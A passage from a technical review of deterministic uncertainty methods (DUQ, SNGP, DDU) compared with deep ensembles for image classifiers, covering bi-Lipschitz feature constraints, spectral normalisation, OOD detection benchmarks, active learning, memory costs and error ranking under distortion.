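K_L · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x − y‖

where K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound makes the features sensitive, so different inputs can't share the same features. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ violates it, because (1, 0) and (1, 50) are 50 units apart and their features are 0 apart. The upper bound makes the features smooth, so a small change to an image can't move its features very far. Without it, a network could satisfy the lower bound by scattering almost identical images across feature space, and it would then generalise poorly.

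With K_L = 0.0625, an image at least 16 units from every training image has a nearest-neighbour distance of at least 1 in feature space. Its features could still have a small Mahalanobis distance and a high Gaussian density, because they could fall near a class mean, in a gap between the training features.

### The gradient penalty

DUQ's gradient penalty pushes the length of the output's gradient with respect to the input towards 1. It works with any architecture, but training applies it only at the training inputs. It also constrains only the gradient's length, so the output can still ignore changes in some input directions. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has gradient (1, 0) everywhere. This gradient has length 1, so the penalty is zero even though x₂ has no effect on the output.

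A model may also perform best on familiar data with the penalty switched off. When Postels and colleagues tuned DUQ to minimise its loss on held-out images, the best penalty weight was 0 in both their MNIST and CIFAR-10 set-ups. The original DUQ experiments tuned the weight differently and kept the penalty.

### Spectral normalisation with residual connections

The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation rescales the matrix so that this factor is no larger than a chosen coefficient. Implementations estimate the factor by multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose once per training update.

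Spectral normalisation limits stretching but doesn't prevent shrinking. For example, the matrix diag(4, 0.1) has a spectral norm of 4. Normalising it to 1 gives diag(1, 0.025), which shrinks the second direction four times as much as before. The activation function can also cause collapse, since a ReLU turns every negative number into zero.

The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + g(x). Suppose g has Lipschitz constant c < 1, so that ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ c‖x − y‖ for all x and y. Two outputs differ by (x − y) + (g(x) − g(y)), where the second part is at most c times as long as the first. The sum is shortest when the two parts point in opposite directions and longest when they point the same way, so the block multiplies every distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

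With several blocks in a row, the factors multiply, giving bounds of (1 − c)ᴸ and (1 + c)ᴸ for L blocks:

| Blocks | c | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 5.06 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 2.18 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ | about 43,700 |

A ResNet-50 has 16 blocks. With c = 0.95, the lower bound is positive but so small that ordinary computer arithmetic would usually round the difference away. The bound describes the worst case, in which every block shrinks the same difference as much as it can. Keeping c near 0.05 would give a useful guarantee, but each block could then change its input only slightly, which would limit what the network could learn.

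### Why the guarantee fails in practice

The published methods generally use coefficients above 1, where the lower bound no longer applies. Mukhoti and colleagues chose a coefficient of 3 for the Dirty-MNIST experiments by cross-validation. Postels and colleagues tuned the methods themselves and chose 6 for both SNGP and DDU on MNIST, and 7 for both on CIFAR-10. With c = 3, the formula gives a lower factor of 1 − 3 = −2, which doesn't limit how much distances can shrink. For example, the constraint permits a block with g(x) = −x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and x + g(x) then maps every input to zero.

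The coefficient also understates how far a block can stretch its input. In SNGP and DDU it limits each convolution separately, so two convolutions with a limit of 3 can together stretch a difference ninefold. Those methods do not limit batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of the features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch-normalisation layers in trained ResNets had Lipschitz constants of up to about 12, and 95% of the channels had constants above 1. DUE normalises these layers as well, which bounds the stretching of the whole network from above. A lower bound would still require c below 1.

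Even with c below 1, ordinary image classifiers can't satisfy the constraint, because they reduce the number of dimensions. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, prove that no function from n dimensions to fewer than n is bi-Lipschitz. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the Wide-ResNet in these experiments turns it into 640 features. They also give a recipe for finding pairs of inputs that collapse:

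1. Start at any image. With 3,072 inputs and 640 outputs, there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features unchanged, to a first approximation.
2. Take a step of length ε in one of these directions. The features change only by an amount proportional to ε².
3. Recompute the directions and repeat, without turning back, until the total distance is C.

This takes C/ε steps, so the total change in the features is proportional to Cε. Shrinking ε makes this change as small as desired, while the distance travelled stays at C. Every such network therefore has distant pairs of inputs with almost identical features. The proof doesn't show that these pairs include natural images, which fill only a small part of the space of possible images. A function can preserve distances within that part and collapse them elsewhere, just as f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ preserves all distances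 along the line x₂ = 0.

### Which part of the remedy works?

If the guarantee doesn't hold, the benefit of the constraint has to be established by experiment. Mukhoti and colleagues trained two architectures on CIFAR-10, each with and without spectral normalisation, and scored inputs by feature density. VGG-16 has no residual connections. The table gives AUROCs:

| Network | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
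|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.868 |
| VGG-16 with spectral normalisation | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Wide-ResNet | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| Wide-ResNet with spectral normalisation | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |

Spectral normalisation made almost no difference to VGG-16, as expected for a network without residual connections. It raised the Wide-ResNet's AUROC by 0.018 on SVHN and by 0.005 or less on the other two sets. When the Wide-ResNet was trained on CIFAR-100, spectral normalisation raised its AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet from 0.781 to 0.831 but left it unchanged on SVHN at 0.875.

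Even without spectral normalisation, the Wide-ResNet did much better than VGG-16, and Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that its residual connections are the reason. But the Wide-ResNet is also a more accurate classifier (96.0% against 93.6%), so the comparison can't isolate the effect of those connections. On SVHN, the gap between the unnormalised networks was even larger for softmax entropy, which doesn't use feature distances, with an AUROC of 0.944 for the Wide-ResNet and 0.858 for VGG-16. Much of the Wide-ResNet's advantage in density could therefore come from its being a better network overall.

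DDU also makes features more sensitive through two smaller changes. In an ordinary ResNet, when a block halves the resolution, its skip connection usually reads only the top-left pixel of each 2 by 2 patch. DDU averages all four pixels instead. It also replaces the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01, so −3 and −7 become −0.03 and −0.07 and remain distinct.

### What survives downsampling

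Smith and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee to explain why the method often works anyway. Convolutional networks reduce an image's resolution in stages, and each stage is equivalent to an ordinary operation followed by keeping only every second pixel, or every n-th. Three rows of pixels show what this does:

| Row of pixels | After keeping every second pixel |
|---|---|
| 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |
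| 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |

Downsampling makes fine stripes indistinguishable from a uniform row, but preserves the broad division into a light half and a dark half. It keeps low frequencies, which vary slowly across the image, and loses high ones. After two stages that each halve the resolution, only frequencies up to a quarter of the original maximum remain.

Smith and colleagues then ask whether residual blocks preserve low-frequency differences. Convolutions multiply each frequency separately, and batch normalisation only rescales and shifts each channel. A ReLU mixes frequencies, but it spreads a difference out across them. If the low-frequency band holds at least as much of the difference between two images as any other band of the same width, the ReLU can't increase the low-frequency part. A residual branch g with a Lipschitz constant below 1 therefore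 shrinks that part, so x + g(x) can't cancel it completely. The low-frequency distance between the outputs then has a positive lower bound, which still holds after downsampling.

The theorem applies only if low frequencies dominate both the difference between the two images and the difference between their features at every later stage. Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove the condition on features without further assumptions. The theorem also requires a Lipschitz constant below 1, which the networks in use don't have. Smith and colleagues report that their broader conclusions still appeared to hold in experiments that relaxed some of these assumptions to match earlier work.

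A Wide-ResNet can also lose differences between inputs when it computes its final features. It averages each of its 640 channels over the whole image, which keeps only the channel's lowest frequency. A difference in layout survives this averaging only if earlier layers have turned it into a difference in the channel averages, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they do.

Mukhoti and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues to support the claim that spectral normalisation makes networks bi-Lipschitz. But Smith and colleagues' main theorem rules this out for any network that reduces dimensions, including the ones used for DDU.

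### Is pixel distance worth preserving?

Even if a network preserved distances between images, these would be pixel distances, which often don't match how much the images differ in meaning. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. Changing every value in a 5 by 5 patch by 0.5 moves it only 0.5 × √75, or about 4.3, even if the patch contained the head of a bird. An uncertainty score that followed pixel distance would therefore be higher for the brightened image than for the one with the changed patch.

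Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a deep feature extractor because, they write, distance in input space is less meaningful for images. Their constraint then ties the extractor to those same input distances, more or less tightly depending on the bounds. With the four blocks in the earlier example, the largest factor by which the extractor may scale a distance is 81 times the smallest, so one pair of images can be 80 times farther apart in pixels than another and still end up closer in feature space. Bounds this loose let the network learn a more meaningful distance, but they also let it shrink differences that matter.

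Postels and colleagues tested whether strengthening the constraint improves uncertainty. They trained DUQ, DDU and SNGP on MNIST with a range of regularisation strengths, along with MIR, which regularises by reconstructing the input. They then rotated the test digits from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. To measure error ranking, they sorted the predictions from least to most uncertain and compared the accuracy of the most certain ones with that of a random selection. The score is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Its correlations with regularisation strength were:

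| Method | Type of regularisation | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | Spectral normalisation | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalisation | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | Reconstruction | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The signs of the correlations for DDU and SNGP are ambiguous because a smaller spectral coefficient means a stronger constraint, and the paper doesn't state whether the correlations account for this. Under either reading, two of the three distance-based methods ranked errors worse as the constraint became stronger. Postels and colleagues also tested OOD detection, using clothing and characters from other alphabets, and again found no clear benefit from a stronger constraint. They suspect that pixel distance is the cause.

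Their experiment leaves other explanations open. They searched spectral coefficients from 1 to 15, so if the correlations come from the same range, none of the networks had a coefficient that guarantees a positive lower bound. The networks had only three hidden layers, all fully connected, and if they had no residual connections, spectral normalisation couldn't have provided a lower bound at any setting. A correlation can also miss a best value in the middle of the range, and they selected a middle value, 6, for DDU and SNGP.

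### Keeping information instead of distances

MIR constrains the features with the reconstruction loss that Postels, Blum and colleagues tested in 2020, rather than with pixel distance. A second network, called a decoder, rebuilds the image from the features during training. The decoder works with any architecture and isn't needed afterwards. Postels and colleagues timed training on a ResNet-50 at 1.14 milliseconds per image for an ordinary softmax network, 1.34 for MIR, 2.26 for DDU and 3.68 for DUQ.

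Reconstruction preserves only the variation present in the training data. In the two-coordinate example, x₂ is always close to 0 in training, so a decoder that outputs 0 for it makes almost no error. The network can still discard x₂, which gives (1, 50) the same feature as (1, 0). Reconstruction would help if x₂ varied in the training data without affecting the label, as background brightness does.

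Contrastive training requires the network to recognise two altered copies of the same image, such as different crops, among copies of many other images. This takes more information than telling classes apart. The choice of alterations determines what the network can ignore. If the copies differ in colour, for example, training favours features that don't depend on colour, and the network may miss an image that is unusual only in its colour. The method also needs large batches because it compares each image with many others.

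An invertible network never maps two different inputs to the same features, so it rules out exact collapse. But an invertible function can still bring inputs extremely close together. For example, tanh is invertible, yet it maps 10 and 50 to values that both round to 1.00000000. A residual network whose g functions all have Lipschitz constants below 1 is invertible and also satisfies the bi-Lipschitz constraint, if it never reduces the number of dimensions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues decided against invertible networks for DUE because such networks use considerably more memory and can be difficult to train.

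Keeping more information can also make a density score worse. An invertible network for CIFAR images needs 3,072 features, so estimating a separate covariance for each class would be even harder than with DDU's 640. Postels and colleagues warn that densities fitted to strongly regularised features may also fail in the same way as generative models of images.

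## How close do these methods come to ensembles at spotting unfamiliar inputs and choosing data to label?

DDU has no formal guarantee against feature collapse, so the evidence for it is empirical. The DDU paper compared the method's density score with ensembles at detecting OOD images and choosing which images to label next. A separate group has since repeated both comparisons.

### DDU against five networks

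For their main OOD test, Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide-ResNets on CIFAR-10 and averaged the AUROCs over 25 runs. They used CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet as near-OOD data and SVHN as far-OOD data.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy of one network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
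| Ensemble of five, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
| Ensemble of five, mutual information | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

On SVHN, DDU and the ensemble differ by less than the reported margins of error. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble's predictive entropy leads by 0.008, and the margins are below 0.001, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. DDU achieves about 70% of the ensemble's improvement over softmax entropy on that set. On Tiny-ImageNet, DDU leads by 0.010 or 0.002, depending on which of the ensemble's two scores it is compared with. DUQ does worse than softmax entropy on all three sets, and SNGP does worse than it on SVHN.

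The result mostly held with other networks. With a ResNet-50, DDU and the ensemble's predictive entropy both scored 0.948 on SVHN, while on CIFAR-100 DDU scored 0.900 and the ensemble 0.899. With Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 instead, DDU scored 0.831 on Tiny-ImageNet, the ensemble 0.830, softmax entropy 0.815 and SNGP 0.789. DUQ has no score in this comparison because its training did not converge on CIFAR-100.

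The ensemble also classified images more accurately, getting 96.6% of CIFAR-10 test images right against 96.0% for DDU, or about 15% fewer errors. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 82.8% and 81.0%. DDU can match an ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, but its predictions on familiar ones are no better than those of the single network it uses.

These comparisons call for caution because the results depend on who runs them. In their 2022 paper on SNGP, Liu, Padhy and colleagues found that SNGP beat an ensemble at telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN, whereas the table shows the ensemble ahead. The two papers used different scores and training set-ups, but in both the new method beat the ensemble on SVHN.

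### ImageNet-O and scores near chance

Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-O, with ensembles of three. The AUROCs were much lower:

| Network | Softmax entropy | DDU | Ensemble, predictive entropy | Ensemble, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.594 | 0.512 | 0.555 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 0.504 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 0.580 |
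| VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.519 | 0.566 |

The scores are low because of how Hendrycks and colleagues selected the images for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2021). They took photographs of things outside ImageNet's thousand categories and kept only those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the thousand. Softmax entropy is close to chance for all three architectures, so images that one network confidently misclassifies evidently tend to cause the same problem in others.

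This selection favours DDU. An ensemble's uncertainty comes from its members' softmax outputs, and the selection removed the images on which those outputs show high uncertainty. It did not filter images by feature density. If the OOD images were instead chosen because a ResNet-50 gives them high feature density, DDU would be the method that performs near chance.

The test shows that density carries some information that the softmax lacks. It doesn't show that DDU would be a better detector on unfiltered images, or that it is a usable detector of ImageNet-O. An AUROC of 0.594 means that DDU ranks about four in ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order.

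Mukhoti and colleagues interpret the VGG-16 results as support for their constraint on the features. VGG-16 has no residual connections, and its feature density performed barely better than chance, while an ensemble of VGG-16 networks scored 0.566. This fits their account, but VGG-16 was also the least accurate of the three networks.

### An independent benchmark

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran 23 uncertainty methods through the same OOD tests, using a Python package they wrote for the purpose. They did not help develop DDU, DUQ or SNGP. They trained ResNet-18s from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet, with three random seeds for each. Their ensembles have ten members.

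For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set is CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD score averages four sets, including SVHN and Textures. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, whose categories are easy to confuse with ImageNet's, and NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that people checked one by one for objects from ImageNet's categories. The far-OOD sets are Textures and iNaturalist, which contains plant and animal photographs.

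| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten, mutual information | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| The same ten networks, credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

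On CIFAR-10, the benchmark confirms the DDU paper's main result. DDU performs as well as the ensemble's mutual information on near-OOD images and slightly better on far-OOD ones. DUQ and SNGP again do worse than a plain network, SNGP in all four columns.

The results differ on ImageNet, where DDU beats the single network on far-OOD images but trails the ensemble. On near-OOD images, it falls almost 0.10 below the single network. Mahalanobis distance had a similar weakness in the near-OOD tests by Ren and colleagues.

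A shortage of data per class may contribute, as it could on CIFAR-100. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, and a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so each class's covariance matrix has zero variance in at least 768 directions. But DDU came out ahead on ImageNet-O using ResNet-50s with the same problem, so the selection of images is a likelier reason for the reversal. SSB-hard also contains photographs from outside ImageNet's thousand categories, but its makers chose whole categories that resemble known ones, rather than keeping only the images that fool a softmax. A softmax score can therefore still detect many of them.

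The ImageNet ensemble may also be weaker than it could be, because all ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differ only through the randomness of fine-tuning. Training ten networks separately from scratch might have widened the gap.

### The ensemble's score matters too

The last row of the table uses the same ten trained networks as the row above it but computes the uncertainty score differently. For each class, the credal wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. It then considers every probability distribution within those limits. Its epistemic uncertainty is the largest entropy among these distributions minus the smallest.

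Suppose there are two classes, and nine members of an ensemble predict 0.99/0.01 while the tenth predicts 0.01/0.99. The mutual information is 0.286, because nine of the ten agree. Each class's probability ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, so the entropy ranges from 0.056 to 0.693 and the credal score is 0.637. A single dissenting network therefore raises the credal score as much as a five-to-five split would.

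With this score, the ensemble beats DDU in every column, including far-OOD detection on CIFAR-10, where it had trailed DDU when scored by mutual information. Some of the apparent success of feature density on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from scoring the ensemble with mutual information, which understates how well the ensemble can detect OOD inputs.

A poor choice of score can lower the AUROC much more. Hofman and colleagues also split the ensemble's uncertainty using the probability of the most likely class instead of entropy. The epistemic part of that measure is zero whenever all the members favour the same class, however much their confidence differs. With this measure, the ensemble's AUROC on CIFAR-10 versus CIFAR-100 fell from 0.901 to 0.799, which would have put it well behind DDU and even behind a single network. Hofman and colleagues conclude that a benchmark should state its uncertainty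 measure as explicitly as its method.

### Rejecting the least certain predictions

The benchmark also includes selective prediction, in which the model declines to answer on the inputs it is least certain about. The score is the accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged over all rejection rates. Suppose one of four predictions is wrong. If it is the most uncertain, accuracy is 75% with no rejections and 100% after one, two or three, an average of 94%. If it is the most certain, accuracy falls from 75% to 67%, 50% and 0% as more predictions are rejected, an average of 48%.

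On ImageNet, the ensemble averaged 93.5%, DDU 92.8%, the single network 92.7% and SNGP 89.2%. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble averaged 99.7%, DDU 99.5%, the single network 99.3%, DUQ 99.2% and SNGP 99.1%. The CIFAR-10 scores differ by less than one percentage point, but the ensemble's average error of 0.3% is less than half the single network's 0.7%. The measure increases with accuracy as well as with better ranking, so some of the ensemble's lead probably comes from making fewer mistakes.

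Hofman and colleagues ranked DDU's predictions by softmax entropy, the score that DDU assigns to familiar inputs, so their comparison did not test its density estimate. Unsurprisingly, DDU and the single network came out almost equal on ImageNet.

### Choosing data to label

Labels often cost more than computation. Active learning tries to reach a given accuracy with fewer of them by letting the model's uncertainty decide what to label:

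1. Label a small random set of examples and train a model on it.
2. Compute an uncertainty score for every example in a large unlabelled pool.
3. Have a person label the examples with the highest scores, and add them to the training set.
4. Retrain the model and repeat until the budget runs out or the accuracy is good enough.

Epistemic uncertainty looks like the natural score for this, since more data can reduce it, and aleatoric uncertainty looks like the wrong one.

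Mukhoti and colleagues tested how well these methods choose data to label, using ResNet-18s on MNIST. They started with 20 labelled digits and added five at a time, up to 300. A single network that chose by softmax entropy needed 245 labels to reach 90% test accuracy. DDU, which chose the digits with the lowest feature density, needed 160. An ensemble of three needed 185 when it chose by predictive entropy and 155 when it chose by mutual information, so DDU was one round of labelling behind the best ensemble. On CIFAR-10, where the labelled set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, DDU again clearly beat softmax entropy and performed about as well as the ensemble.

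Density is surprising in that it works at all with so few labels. Twenty labelled digits in ten classes is two per class, and the covariance of two feature vectors has variance in only one of 512 directions. Even 300 labels give at most about 29 such directions per class. At this stage the fitted Gaussians probably behave more like a distance to the few labelled digits than an estimate of density, but a distance may be enough for finding digits unlike those already labelled.

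### A pool full of ambiguous digits

Because MNIST contains few ambiguous digits, Mukhoti and colleagues also built a harder pool from Dirty-MNIST images, with 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The test set still consisted of ordinary digits. A model choosing at random would find, on average, fewer than four ordinary digits in its first 220 picks.

DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, whereas the network using softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%. Softmax entropy is highest for ambiguous digits, so that network kept selecting digits whose labels were nearly random. The ensemble did well with mutual information but worse than DDU with predictive entropy, and the gap grew with the training set. DUQ, SNGP and the density of a VGG-16 all did clearly worse than DDU.

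This is the strongest result in favour of DDU, since it tests the property that Mukhoti and colleagues designed the method to have. It is also an extreme case, because the pool was built so that 98% of it is ambiguous.

### Why uncertainty can choose worse than chance

Hofman and colleagues ran active learning on CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets, *Letter* and *RandomRBF*. *Letter* describes 20,000 capital letters by numerical features, and *RandomRBF* is a synthetic set of a million examples in five classes. They report test accuracy averaged over the rounds of labelling. Their main baseline is margin sampling, which picks the examples where a single network's two highest class probabilities are closest.

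| Method and score | CIFAR-10 | *Letter* | *RandomRBF* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random choice | 0.794 | 0.934 | 0.875 |
| Single network, margin sampling | 0.815 | 0.959 | 0.890 |
| DUQ, kernel distance | 0.824 | 0.202 | 0.803 |
| SNGP, mutual information | 0.739 | 0.286 | 0.649 |
| DDU, feature density | 0.814 | 0.943 | 0.693 |
| DDU, softmax entropy | 0.819 | 0.956 | 0.839 |
| Ensemble of ten, mutual information | 0.843 | 0.960 | 0.783 |
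| Ensemble of ten, predictive entropy | 0.843 | 0.959 | 0.857 |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble leads a single network that uses margin sampling by 0.028. Hofman and colleagues attribute most of this lead to the ensemble's stronger predictions, because an ensemble that picks images at random matches the single network with margin sampling. If it matches exactly, averaging ten networks improves the result by 0.021 even with randomly chosen images, which is three quarters of the lead. Someone who only wants to choose good images therefore gains less from an ensemble than the full lead in the table.

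They also write that DUQ, with a single model, comes close to the ensembles. DUQ has the highest score of the single-network methods in the table, but its 0.824 is closer to margin sampling's 0.815 than to the deep ensemble's 0.843. DDU's density does no better than margin sampling, which needs no density estimate and no change to the network.

The results are much worse on tabular data. DUQ and SNGP averaged 20% and 29% accuracy on *Letter*, where a plain network trained on randomly chosen examples reached 93%. Failures that large come from the classifiers rather than from a poor choice of examples to label. The benchmark took its settings mostly from the original papers, which developed DUQ and SNGP largely on images, and those settings may not suit a small network on tabular data. That network also lacks the residual connections that DDU relies on.

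On *RandomRBF*, no score based on epistemic uncertainty beat random choice. DDU's density averaged 0.693 and the ensemble's mutual information 0.783, against 0.875 for random choice. DDU and the ensemble both did better with a score that includes aleatoric uncertainty, but still worse than random choice. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels help to locate the boundary.

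The size of the pool may matter too. Their appendix gives a budget of 100 labels per round for *RandomRBF* (the main text gives 1,000), from a pool of about 800,000 examples. With 100 labels, selecting by density takes only the strangest 1 in 8,000. Hardly any test examples resemble these, so labeling them does little for test accuracy. The MNIST pool was much smaller, and almost every image in it was an ordinary digit.

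Whether to avoid ambiguous examples therefore depends on why they are ambiguous. In the pool of blended digits, they were mostly noise, and selecting by density or mutual information helped because it avoided them. In the tables, the examples with uncertain labels seem to have been the more useful ones. The best results on the two tables, 0.971 and 0.893, both came from a single network using margin sampling and label smoothing, a standard training technique that softens the target labels.

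### What a single network saves

Hofman and colleagues report that training on CIFAR-10 takes about 30 minutes for a single model and about five hours for an ensemble-based one. On ImageNet, it takes about three hours for a single model and about 25 hours for an ensemble-based one. These are rough figures for whole groups of methods, and they don't separate DDU from a plain network.

The constraints on the features slow training, which offsets some of the time saved by training one network instead of several. In the timings by Postels, Segu and colleagues, DDU took twice as long to train as an ordinary softmax network. By that measure, a five-member ensemble takes 2.5 times as long to train as DDU. Mukhoti and colleagues describe DDU as three times faster than their three-network ensemble in active learning, which matches the number of networks to train. If spectral normalisation also doubled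 the training time there, DDU would be only 1.5 times faster.

The reduction in computing time is larger at prediction. In the tests described earlier, DUQ took only 25% longer than one softmax network, and SNGP on BERT took about a fifth as long as the ensemble. In the published version of the DDU paper, Mukhoti and colleagues extend the comparison to semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and describe DDU as significantly faster to compute than an ensemble.

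Memory depends on the number of classes, because DDU stores a separate covariance matrix for each one. At four bytes per number, the sizes work out as follows:

| What must be stored | CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of one network | 146 MB | 102 MB |
| Weights of five networks | 730 MB | 510 MB |
| DDU's means and covariances | 16 MB | 16.8 GB |

The density model is a small addition to the network with ten classes, but with a thousand it takes up more than 30 times as much memory as a five-member ensemble, or about 16 times if one stores only half of each symmetric matrix. Evaluating all thousand Gaussians takes about 4 billion multiplications per image, roughly as many as running the ResNet-50. Sharing one covariance matrix across classes, as Lee and colleagues did, would avoid most of this storage, but Mukhoti and colleagues report that separate matrices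 work better for detecting OOD inputs.

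## Do these scores show when a prediction is likely to be wrong?

A deployed network often has to classify familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as a street in fog. The correct label is then one of the classes it learned, and the user wants to know whether the network predicted the right one. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues studied this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), before DUQ, SNGP and DDU existed. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, including blur and noise, at five strengths each. Ensembles of ten networks remained the most accurate, and under strong distortion their predicted probabilities stayed closest to the observed frequencies.

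Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come simply from having more weights. But on rotated and translated digits, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over each weight did best. On ad-click data, Monte Carlo dropout gave better probabilities than the ensemble once more than 60% of the categorical values were random.

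Ovadia and colleagues left out methods with a separate OOD detector, including the Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues, because their different modelling assumptions make a fair comparison hard. So the study made ensembles the benchmark under shift without testing any distance or density score. It did test a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer, an early method related to SNGP and DUE. This network did no better than two other last-layer methods, which did worse than an ordinary network on distorted images.

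### Calibration and error ranking

A calibrated network is right on 80% of the predictions to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. Error ranking ignores the numbers themselves and asks only whether wrong predictions get higher uncertainty than right ones. A model can do well on either and badly on the other. Suppose two models each make ten predictions and get eight right:

| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | AUROC for finding mistakes |
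|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which predictions to check. Model B is badly overconfident, yet it gives every wrong prediction lower confidence than every correct one. That ranking is what a hospital needs if it has time to review only 50 scans a day and wants to pick the ones most likely to be wrong. Calibrated probabilities are needed when a system has to weigh the harm of a mistake against the harm of a delay.

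Developers often correct calibration by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant fitted on held-out familiar images. With two classes, this leaves the ranking unchanged. The method also relies on new images resembling the held-out ones. Ovadia and colleagues found that it gave low calibration error on clean and slightly distorted images, but that the error rose steeply as distortion increased.

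A distance or log density isn't a probability, so it has no calibration error until someone converts it to a probability. Postels and colleagues (2022) therefore measured how well each method ranks wrong predictions as more uncertain than correct ones. They call this calibration, so they describe a method as poorly calibrated when it ranks them badly.

### Selective prediction and rAULC

Selective prediction, as in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, puts a ranking to use, but its average accuracy also rewards a good classifier. The relative area under the lift curve (rAULC), which Postels and colleagues introduced, adjusts for the classifier's accuracy:

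1. Sort the N predictions from least to most uncertain.
2. For each k from 1 to N, compute the accuracy on the k least uncertain predictions and divide it by the overall accuracy, which is what a random order would give on average.
3. Average the N ratios and subtract 1. A random order now scores 0 on average.
4. Divide by the score of a perfect order, in which every right prediction comes before every wrong one. A perfect order now scores 1.

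With four predictions, one of them wrong, the result depends on where the mistake falls in the order:

| Place of the mistake | Accuracy on the 1, 2, 3 and 4 most certain | rAULC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, least certain | 100%, 100%, 100%, 75% | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 100%, 100%, 67%, 75% | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Second | 100%, 50%, 67%, 75% | −0.11 | 0.33 |
| First, most certain | 0%, 50%, 67%, 75% | −1.44 | 0 |

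As a wrong prediction moves up the ranking towards the most certain predictions, AUROC falls by the same amount at each step, while rAULC falls by a larger amount each time. This is because a mistake near the top lowers the accuracy at every point after it. The rAULC therefore penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

### Distorted photographs

Postels and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, versions of the test sets with 15 kinds of distortion at five strengths. For each distortion, they pooled the clean images with the images at all five strengths and computed both measures, then averaged the results over the 15 distortions and five training runs.

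| Method | CIFAR-10-C, AUROC | CIFAR-10-C, rAULC | CIFAR-100-C, AUROC | CIFAR-100-C, rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| Softmax entropy of one network | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| PostNet | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
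| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | – | – |
| DDU, density only | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |

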